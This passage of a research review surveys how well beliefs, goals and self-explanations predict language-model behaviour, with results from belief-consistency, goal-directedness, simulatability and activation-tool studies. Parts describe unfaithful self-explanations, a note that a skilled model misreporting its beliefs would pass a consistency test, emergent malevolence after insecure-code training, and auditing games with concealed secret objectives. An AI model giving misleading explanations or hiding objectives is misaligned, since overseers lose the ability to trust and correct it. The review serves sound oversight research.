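Smolin and Wilder fitted the rules on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred z from the answers to the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the answers. They compared nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

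For highly capable models, the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95. Guessing would score 0.5. R², the share of the variation in answers that the predictions account for, was between 60% and 90%. Both measures were much lower for less capable models. Their tendency to say "yes" still rose with z, but weakly and noisily, while the most capable models came close to switching from "no" to "yes" at a fixed threshold.

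Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, checking whether the rules carry over to new kinds of questions. They fitted the rules on two of the three framings and predicted answers in the third, then did the same with the three domains, and finally changed both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Results for the smaller models got significantly worse.

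These transfer results are stronger evidence for the belief description than the first set. A habit such as "it says yes for older patients" might predict screening decisions about as well as a belief does, but it doesn't help predict the model's behaviour in Werewolf. The observer still needs some of the model's answers about a case before predicting the rest, so the method doesn't predict what the model will believe about a new patient.

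One answer is usually enough to predict a model's behaviour. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. It was a much poorer summary for weak models. Weak models also treated equivalent decisions differently, and many required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same decision in another form. This could be risk aversion, and an observer can allow for it by learning a separate threshold for each framing. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

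All of these are single decisions about a yes-or-no fact, which are very different from the work of an agent that edits files for an hour. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) extends the idea a little, to models that choose a series of experiments and learn from the results. It reports that the models' stated beliefs agreed well with what they selected.

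### When a model reasons before it answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and chance affects what they write. To measure how much this affects the answers, Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about a case five separate times and asked it for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. They did this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases in each domain.

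About half the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case came from differences in the reasoning before the answer. A model whose reasoning has led it to suspect a player will keep giving high probabilities, while a fresh copy with the same transcript may reason its way to a lower one. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions that followed another, but answers that followed the same reasoning as the decision generally predicted it better, sometimes substantially.

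An observer who can read the model's reasoning, or question the model after it has reasoned, therefore has an advantage over one who asks a fresh copy. This may also explain some of the mismatches other researchers have found between models' stated beliefs and their actions, because they often ask for the two in separate conversations.

### Actions that reveal more than the stated belief

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), including Wilder, started from the probability the model stated instead of inferring a belief from many answers. They asked whether the model's actions could have come from a roughly rational agent that really held the stated belief, whatever its preferences. For that to be possible, two conditions have to hold.

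The first is sufficiency, which means that once we know the model's stated probability, its action adds no information about the true answer. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it, so the stated probability matches the overall rate. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 of these patients, of whom 18 have it, and clears the other 60, of whom 12 have it. The disease rates in the two groups are 45% and 20%, so the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

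The second condition is monotonicity. As the model's stated probability of disease rises, its choices must shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues proved that these two conditions are essentially all that an outside observer can test without assuming the agent's goals. If both hold, the model behaves exactly like some near-rational agent with the stated belief. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs with enough skill would also pass.

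They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict test of sufficiency. To see how much this mattered, the researchers measured how far knowing the action improved a prediction of the patient's true condition, once the stated probability was known:

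| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from also knowing the action |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. That is fair on average but not for heart disease, where the reduction was about 10% for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. Monotonicity held up better. Only one combination, Llama on fever, clearly violated it, and nine clearly satisfied it. The other six were consistent with a weaker version, in which some rises in the stated probability leave the choices unchanged.

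In a related check, Smolin and Wilder found that, for capable models, the decisions contained little information about the true answer beyond the inferred belief. The two results are compatible. Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from all 16 answers. A single stated probability is a noisier measurement, so the action will contain some of the information it misses.

### Bets against their own beliefs

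Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a much more negative conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. In three settings, they tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked the models how likely various future events were, then gave them $100 to bet on the same events at prediction-market odds. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market odds imply 40%, and against it if they imply 90%. No model's bets matched its stated beliefs more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their stated beliefs in most cases. Nearly all the models had handled bets on a fair coin sensibly, so they could do the arithmetic. The models' bets also went the same way about 90% of the time when the researchers changed how much the models should care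 about large losses.

In the second setting, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if unsure. A consistent model would search more often when it had reported less confidence. Most did so to some extent, but confidence and searching were effectively unrelated for a few combinations of model and measure. In the third setting, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed it. The models kept confident answers only somewhat more often than doubtful ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

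A well-calibrated model, one that is right about 70% of the time when it says 70%, is not necessarily the safest to predict. Calibration had an average correlation of only 0.17 with consistency across the experiments, compared with 0.51 for performance on the task, though both figures are imprecise because only seven models were tested. Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between belief and action, and think both probably contribute. Their ways of measuring confidence may miss the belief the model acts on, and the model may have no stable confidence to measure.

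Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied how language models' beliefs change with evidence. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that a patient is ill, and estimates that a positive test is four times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a positive result should raise the probability of illness to 50%. If the model gives 35% instead, its beliefs are inconsistent. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of getting models to take in evidence. Some produced nearly exact Bayesian updates and others departed from the rule, but the departures often led to better performance on the final task. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, so correct reasoning from it gives worse answers. In the example, the model may have learned from experience that 35% is about right, while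 its estimate that a positive test is four times as likely in ill patients is wrong.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to predict a model by working out what it should conclude from its other beliefs. Asking the model for its conclusion directly might give a better forecast. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* studied models before any training as assistants, and its results suggest that bigger models update their beliefs more coherently. But Samanta (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models and found that larger ones were better at inferring hidden facts from evidence, though not reliably better at using those facts to predict outcomes.

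### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's tests showed the same kind of inconsistency that Pal and colleagues found, and GPT-5.6 Terra is much newer than any model Pal and colleagues tested. But capability can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than far smaller models.

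The tasks also differ in where the odds came from. Smolin and Wilder set the terms of their bets themselves, so the odds contained no information about the patient. In the prediction market, the odds were other people's forecasts, and the model saw them only when it was time to bet. A model that adopted the market's estimate would have had no reason to prefer either side. The model was instructed to bet in line with its own beliefs, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out.

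The most important difference between the studies is the standard they used. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best bet for the stated belief. Smolin and Wilder asked whether an observer could predict the answer after learning how the model usually responds to that kind of question. A model that always demands twice the odds it should accept fails the first standard, but an observer who has learned this habit can easily predict its answers. The second standard is the relevant one for forecasting, provided the observer has seen enough of the model's decisions to learn its habits. If the observer has only a stated probability and the theory of rational choice, the first standard is the relevant one.

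*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives an example of such a habit. It tested models on questions they could decline to answer, with penalties for wrong answers that could be heavy. The models' stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when it implied that declining would score better. Noticing that they nearly always answer would therefore predict their behaviour better than assuming that they maximise their score.

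The confidence a model reports may also not be quite the belief an observer wants to measure. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models give an answer and a confidence, then decide whether to commit to the answer or withhold it. The confidence was more closely related to whether the model committed than to whether it was right. Reported confidence is therefore fairly useful for predicting what the model will do next, though it is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

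Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's probabilities were consistent with each other. They checked, for example, whether its overall probability of disease matched the average of its probabilities for different groups of patients, weighted by its estimate of how common each group was. The models were usually much further off than a statistical model trained on the data, and those that had done well on the tests comparing probabilities with actions didn't necessarily do better here. So a model that breaks the rules of probability may still have beliefs that predict what it does.

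### Ability and effort

Beliefs predict actions only in combination with a goal. In the experiments so far, the model was given a goal in the question, such as finding sick patients or winning points, and made a single decision. When a task takes many steps, an observer also has to know how fully the model will pursue the goal it was given to predict its behaviour.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate this from ability. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues gives a low score to an agent that tries hard and does badly. Everitt and colleagues instead compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all the abilities it has:

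goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to pick two blocks and stack them into the tallest tower it can. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is off by a random amount, so an accurate estimate takes several measurements. The researchers first had the model only measure blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

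Suppose towers of random blocks average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A less capable model whose simulated builder also averages 16.5 cm would score 1 for the same towers, because it did as well as it could.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with up to five blocks. Most fell short of a full score, usually because they measured too little. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then started building without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

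An observer who knew the goal and had tested each ability separately would therefore have expected better towers than the models built. Knowing how a model scored on another task would have helped, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. But all these tests used one toy world, and Everitt and colleagues think that establishing whether the score predicts behaviour generally would take hundreds of tasks in many domains.

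The models may also have been fully pursuing a slightly different goal. Developers train models to be brief and to finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Assuming that a model wants a tall tower and wants to finish soon might predict the measurements better than assuming that it wants a tall tower but lacks motivation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it only measures progress towards the goal in the instructions.

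### The useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a map of a small grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as one would expect if it were trying to reach the square and sometimes failing.

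They then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. This is some evidence that the agent is better described as heading for the goal square than as following a habit such as preferring to go right. When there was a locked door, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

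Then the researchers removed the door but left the key, so fetching it could only waste steps. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected that key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal 71% of the time on these grids, compared with 76% on matching grids without a key.

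"It takes the shortest route to the goal" is still a good description of this agent, correctly predicting about 97% of its moves in the grids with a useless key and no door. But the goal alone gives the wrong prediction about the key in roughly one run in six, and no prediction when two routes are equally short. Allowing for random errors doesn't fix this, because the errors are systematic. "It heads for the goal and is drawn to keys" would predict the agent's behaviour better.

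The difficulty is knowing to add the second part. Rotating a grid doesn't introduce any new objects, so an agent can pass every such test and still be drawn to a key the first time it sees one. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the attraction comes from the model's training data, where keys in games usually lead to progress. If so, other objects may attract it too, and the instructions can't be used to predict which ones. The agent's moves also can't show whether it mistakenly believes the key is useful or wants keys for their own sake. Armstrong and Mindermann described this same problem of separating errors from preferences.

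### Looking for the agent's map

To investigate the agent's mistakes, Arghal and colleagues looked for its beliefs inside the network. They trained a probe, a small separate network that takes another network's internal activity as input, to predict what the agent represented at each square of the grid. The probe got about 70% of squares right, and up to 76% for grids of one size. The resulting map was blurred. It placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but showed the walls poorly. After the model wrote out its reasoning, the map became harder to recover from its internal activity, but its next move became easier to predict.

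On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves made sense on this decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were correct on the decoded one, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good, so some mistakes will match a blurred map by luck. The real grid also predicted moves better overall, since about 87% of them were correct on it. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to shift the agent or the goal, nothing changed unless they did so in every layer at once. They had found information about the grid inside the model, but hadn't shown that the model uses the map they decoded to choose its moves. For now, an observer who can see the grid gains little from the probe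 when predicting the next move, though the probe may help explain a mistake after it happens.

### What the beliefs belong to

An engineer who infers a belief from one conversation has to decide where else it applies. With the warehouse robot this is easy, because there is one robot. A language model may be holding thousands of conversations at once, and playing different characters in them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the possible owners of its beliefs:

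| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, wherever it runs | Behaves very differently in different contexts |
| Physical instance | The hardware running the network | One conversation can move between machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model in a single conversation | A service may switch models partway through |
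| Thread | The conversation, whichever models take part | Spreads one owner over several models |
| Persona | A character the model adopts, in one conversation or in many | A prompt can change the character |

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers favours the thread, while Goldstein and Lederman doubt that beliefs and desires can adequately predict a whole model's behaviour. Jonathan Birch thinks that only the transcript and the network persist through a conversation, and that the character who seems to be talking is therefore an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each new word also draws on a large store of internal results from earlier words. They think the best candidates are the virtual instance and two kinds of persona, one confined to a conversation and one shared across conversations.

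For prediction, a belief can belong partly to one conversation and partly to all copies of the model, as Smolin and Wilder's experiment on reasoning suggests. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds a similar pattern. When researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers frequently broke basic rules, such as the requirement that they add up to 1. Within a single conversation, the stronger models' answers were mostly coherent.

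A model may not hold a stable belief even within one conversation if it hasn't written the belief down. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which a model secretly picks something and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The models struggled to stick to one choice, and what they seemed to have picked changed during the game. An observer could reason correctly from the first five answers and still mispredict the sixth. It would be safer to have the model write down its choice where it can read it later.

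Personas matter most when a model's persona changes. Beckmann and Butlin discuss experiments in which a model trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to behave malevolently in unrelated conversations. An observer could have expected this wider change by recognising a different persona, but not by treating the change as a belief about code. Smolin and Wilder studied only a model's ordinary behaviour as an assistant, so their successful predictions in new domains don't show that the same beliefs would carry over to a new persona.

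## Experiments on whether explanations improve prediction

To infer a language model's belief about a case, an observer needs some of its other answers about that case. It would be easier to ask the model why it answered as it did and predict its later answers from the reply. Language models readily give such self-explanations, which usually sound sensible but may not be faithful, meaning they may not reflect what determined the answer. Nobody has a list of the true reasons to compare them with, so researchers check whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the question changes.

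### How the test works

This is the test of counterfactual simulatability. Hase and Bansal ran a version of it with students, but many researchers now use other language models as predictors, because they can make thousands of predictions cheaply. Suppose a model reads patients' records and judges whether they have heart disease. The test goes as follows:

1. The researchers give the model the record of a man in his forties who gets chest pain during exercise.
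2. The model answers that he has heart disease.
3. It explains that the pain during exercise was the deciding sign.
4. The researchers pick a changed input, such as the record of a similar man without the pain.
5. A predictor sees the first record, the model's answer and the changed record, and predicts the model's new answer.
6. The predictor makes a second prediction with the explanation as well.
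7. The researchers run the model on the changed record and score both predictions.

Over many pairs of records, this gives the predictor's accuracy with and without explanations. The uplift is hard to compare across tests, because a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain only five points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the uplift by the largest gain possible. They call the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

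NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the predictor has gained 10 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is one third. An NSG of 1 means every prediction is now right, zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

The test evaluates the explanation, not the behaviour it describes. In an example from *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model explains that it refuses a request exactly when the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a bad policy, but if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can use it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which harmful ones it will answer.

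### Eighteen models explain their answers

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets. Three were medical, three were about incomes, employees leaving their jobs and the results of a bank's marketing, and one consisted of dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. Apart from the dilemmas, the changed inputs were other real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models acted as predictors. Here are the average results for five of the 18 models:

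| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The best explanations therefore corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Larger Qwen models gave more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but there was no clear trend with size among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

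Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. Explanations were highly misleading in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the leading models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. A reader who believed this would have predicted that it would still drive straight on if the men and women were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, it swerved into the men.

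The label "highly misleading" is slightly unfair, because the predictors might have been wrong about some of these cases without the explanation too. NSG also differed widely between subjects, averaging 43% on diabetes and only 6% on the dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30% on the dilemmas, which means the model's explanations made predictions of its moral choices worse.

In the income task, changing a person's education made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing their sex or race did not. The misleading explanations therefore look more like trouble putting a judgment into words than an attempt to hide the use of sensitive features. The models also had no obvious reason to hide anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open how well the results carry over to a model that does.

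### How the design can distort the result

The choice of changed inputs can determine the result. If only one feature changes at a time, the test can't show whether the explanation captures how features combine. If the changed input is too remote, the predictor needs knowledge that no explanation of the first answer would contain. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, someone would also need to know how much it thinks a dollar bill weighs. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by staying close to the original record. When they allowed up to three and then five features to differ, the explanations of the one model they tested became steadily less useful.

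In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that tests based on altered inputs are often poorly suited to language models. A missing comma can change a model's answer, the same input can get different answers on different runs, and artificial text can provoke refusals that have nothing to do with the explanation. Using real records helps with the last problem. To measure the effect of randomness, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the changed questions repeatedly. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%. The actual predictors reached 36% with explanations, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

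The measured benefit of explanations also depends on what the baseline predictors see. In the main experiment, they saw the model's first answer but not its explanation. When Mayne and colleagues hid the first question and answer from them, the smallest Qwen model's explanations went from being ranked the least helpful in its family to the most helpful. This model gives the same answer to almost every question, so a predictor learns a lot from seeing a single answer, regardless of the explanation.

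The size of the gain depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 to 12. Normalising the gain (NSG) narrows this difference but doesn't remove it. The strongest predictor's accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%, and the weakest's rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. All five also predicted too often that the model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a new one 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. Part of the gain therefore comes from correcting this bias.

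A predictor may even ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. On several datasets, predictors given only the task and the class names matched the classifier over 70% of the time. They seem to have mostly done the classification task themselves, and explanations changed few of their predictions. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions less accurate.

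One remedy is to hide the names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0". But with the names hidden, an explanation that revealed only that Class 0 meant "surgeon" scored higher than every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including this empty explanation as a comparison, using several predictors, and testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

### People become more confident than accurate

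Language models are also a poor substitute for people in this test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. They saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

Participants' accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could well be chance. Their average confidence rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may come from considering the question a second time.

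Predictions improved most, by six points, when the second question included extra facts, but they didn't improve overall on questions that language models had written. People's comments help explain why. Explanations were useful when they contained a criterion that applied directly to the second question, but made predictions worse when they contained a persuasive detail that didn't settle it. For example, one person read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about police officers.

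Language models in the same experiment gained far more from the explanations, around 30 points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. The models could decline to guess, so part of the gain probably came from guessing more often. On questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. An explanation that helps a language model predict may therefore not help a person.

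### Highlighted evidence and written reasoning

The same test works for both feature scores and self-explanations, which are otherwise hard to compare because they look so different. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* applies it to three small open models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The changed input was another question about the same passage. The researchers turned feature scores into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", and GPT-5 mini made the predictions.

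| Explanation given to the predictor | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence with the highest score | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence and its most important word | 8 to 9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| High-scoring evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | About 2 |
| The word with the highest score | −1 to 1 |

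The predictor did much better with a plain template containing the right sentence than with fluent prose based on the same scores. A single word gave it almost no information.

The large gain from step-by-step reasoning may overstate how much the reasoning reveals about the model, because reasoning that contains the answer to the changed question will help a predictor regardless. In one example, the changed question is about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention such an office. Llama 3's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for Llama 3 itself, so most of what it contained was about the passage.

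Mayne and colleagues got the opposite ranking with Qwen models, where explanations of about 135 words were more useful than reasoning of about 720 words. A patient's record is only a few lines long, so the predictor probably needs no help reading it and benefits more from a short list of what mattered.

### Explaining surprising behaviour in real conversations

Sorting short records into two classes is easier to explain than most of what language models do. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that looks for strange behaviour in ordinary use. It runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second language model reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. It then edits the prompt in several ways, runs the model again after each edit, and counts how often the behaviour still occurs.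 A judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause of the behaviour.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so the call randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation put the top of the range at 9, a mistake it made in 26 of 30 responses. Gemma evidently relied on what the parameter names "max" and "min" suggested. When the system renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared about 57% of the time. Adding a comment that explained what "max" and "min" did reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%.

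Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. A predictor reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. In the true cases the edit had changed the rate by 50 points or more, and in the false ones by 15 or less. The false cases were hard to spot because the investigating model had selected each of those edits as worth trying.

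Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into a short list of active features, each with a label. The table gives each predictor's concordance index, which here measures how often it ranked a true claim above a false one.

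| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight automated search for better instructions for using the tools.

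The predictors did use the tools. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different function, and changing that setting stopped the lookup. A predictor that read only the conversation noticed the default setting. Another, which had the natural-language autoencoder, inferred from descriptions full of famous streamers that Gemma had picked a celebrity, and wrongly predicted that changing the setting would make no difference.

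The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but it hardly ever mentioned that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output included such a link for 3 of 479 true claims. The conversation already gave the predictor the feature and the behaviour, so the tool added little.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave predictors the models' own explanations of their strange behaviour, but this didn't improve accuracy. They suggest that the positive result from Mayne and colleagues may depend on the kind of task. With a patient's record, a model only has to name which of a dozen labelled features mattered, whereas in a long conversation almost any phrase could be the cause. CHIVE also selects behaviour that surprised a strong language model, so the obvious explanation is more likely to be wrong.

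### Why the same kinds of tools help in auditing games

Tools that read activations have done well in auditing games. In a typical game, researchers train a model to have a quirk, such as a secret objective, and to conceal it. Auditors then try to find the quirk, some with a tool and some without. Karvonen and colleagues chose their three tools because these tools had helped in such games.

They think narrowly trained quirks and natural behaviour differ in where the cause lies. Training a model narrowly on a quirk tends to leave a trace unrelated to the conversation. For example, one model learned to keep a secret word. To find it, an auditor can read which concepts are active just as the model starts its reply, then pick out those that appear nowhere in the conversation. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stands out.

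The same contrast applies to the warehouse robot. If someone had secretly trained it to take every tenth parcel to bay 9, finding "bay 9" active in its network during a delivery to bay 4 would be a valuable clue. But the engineer learns nothing new from finding "bay 4" and "aisle blocked" active during a left turn. The engineer wants to know whether the blockage caused the turn, which a list of active concepts doesn't show.

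Results in auditing games also vary with how researchers implant the quirk. A tool's success in a game is therefore good evidence that it can find an anomaly, but weaker evidence that it can explain why a model made an ordinary mistake.

### Training models to explain themselves better

If explanations can be scored by how well they support predictions, developers can train models to improve the score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this for the reasoning that models write before answering. They added a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours answer B. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted how it would answer the same question without the cue. Training reinforced the reasoning if the prediction was right. If it was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state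 the cue's influence correctly and was trained on the new version.

Hase and Potts aimed to make a model report when a cue had influenced it, not to stop the cue from influencing it. They scored predictors on identifying the cases where the cue mattered without raising false alarms about the others. Training improved this score by 35 points. But when the changed inputs were more varied, such as a question about a different mixture or about "least" instead of "most", accuracy improved by only 2 points. The training also didn't carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for it.

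This gap suggests that success with planted cues is weak evidence about explanations in general. With a planted cue, the model only has to learn to report whether that one cue affected its answer. The varied test was also harder by design, because Hase and Potts kept only the questions where the predictor and the model disagreed about the right answer.

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's experiments, which cover thousands of different causes, to train two models to say whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new conversations, on conversations from a different source, and on planted cues, which were not in the training data. On new conversations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same text. Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained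 specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

A self-explanation would be especially valuable if it contained information that nobody could get by watching the model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that self-explanations contain such information. Experiments testing this hypothesis have had conflicting results.

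Mayne and colleagues found evidence that models explain their own behaviour better than other models can. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In every family, the models' own explanations were more useful for predicting their behaviour, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when models predicted behaviour directly. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen's behaviour, and Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. The result was the same when both models were trained on data about Llama's behaviour.

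| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Explain the classification of a short record | Say whether an edit would change a strange behaviour |
| What the outsider had learned about the model | Nothing | The results of about 24,000 experiments |
| Models compared | Three from each of five families | Two small models |
| Advantage of the model itself | 1.7 to 4.3 points | None |

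The outsider's knowledge is probably the most important difference. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the outside models were explaining their own answers, which happened to match those of the model being predicted. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the person had joined, while Claude stressed low pay, a junior post, age and education. The two models then disagreed about a better educated employee who had stayed longer. Claude's explanation was a bad guide to GPT-5.2's predictions because it described Claude's reasons.

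So a self-explanation contains information specific to the model that gave it. Mayne and colleagues conclude that this information can't be derived from the model's inputs and outputs. Their comparison doesn't establish that, because no outsider had studied the model's other answers. When Karvonen and colleagues let an outsider study a model's other answers, the advantage disappeared. But they tested only small models on a yes-or-no task, and they can't explain why earlier researchers found an advantage with the same two models when the test used planted cues. They suggest that an advantage might still emerge with more training data.

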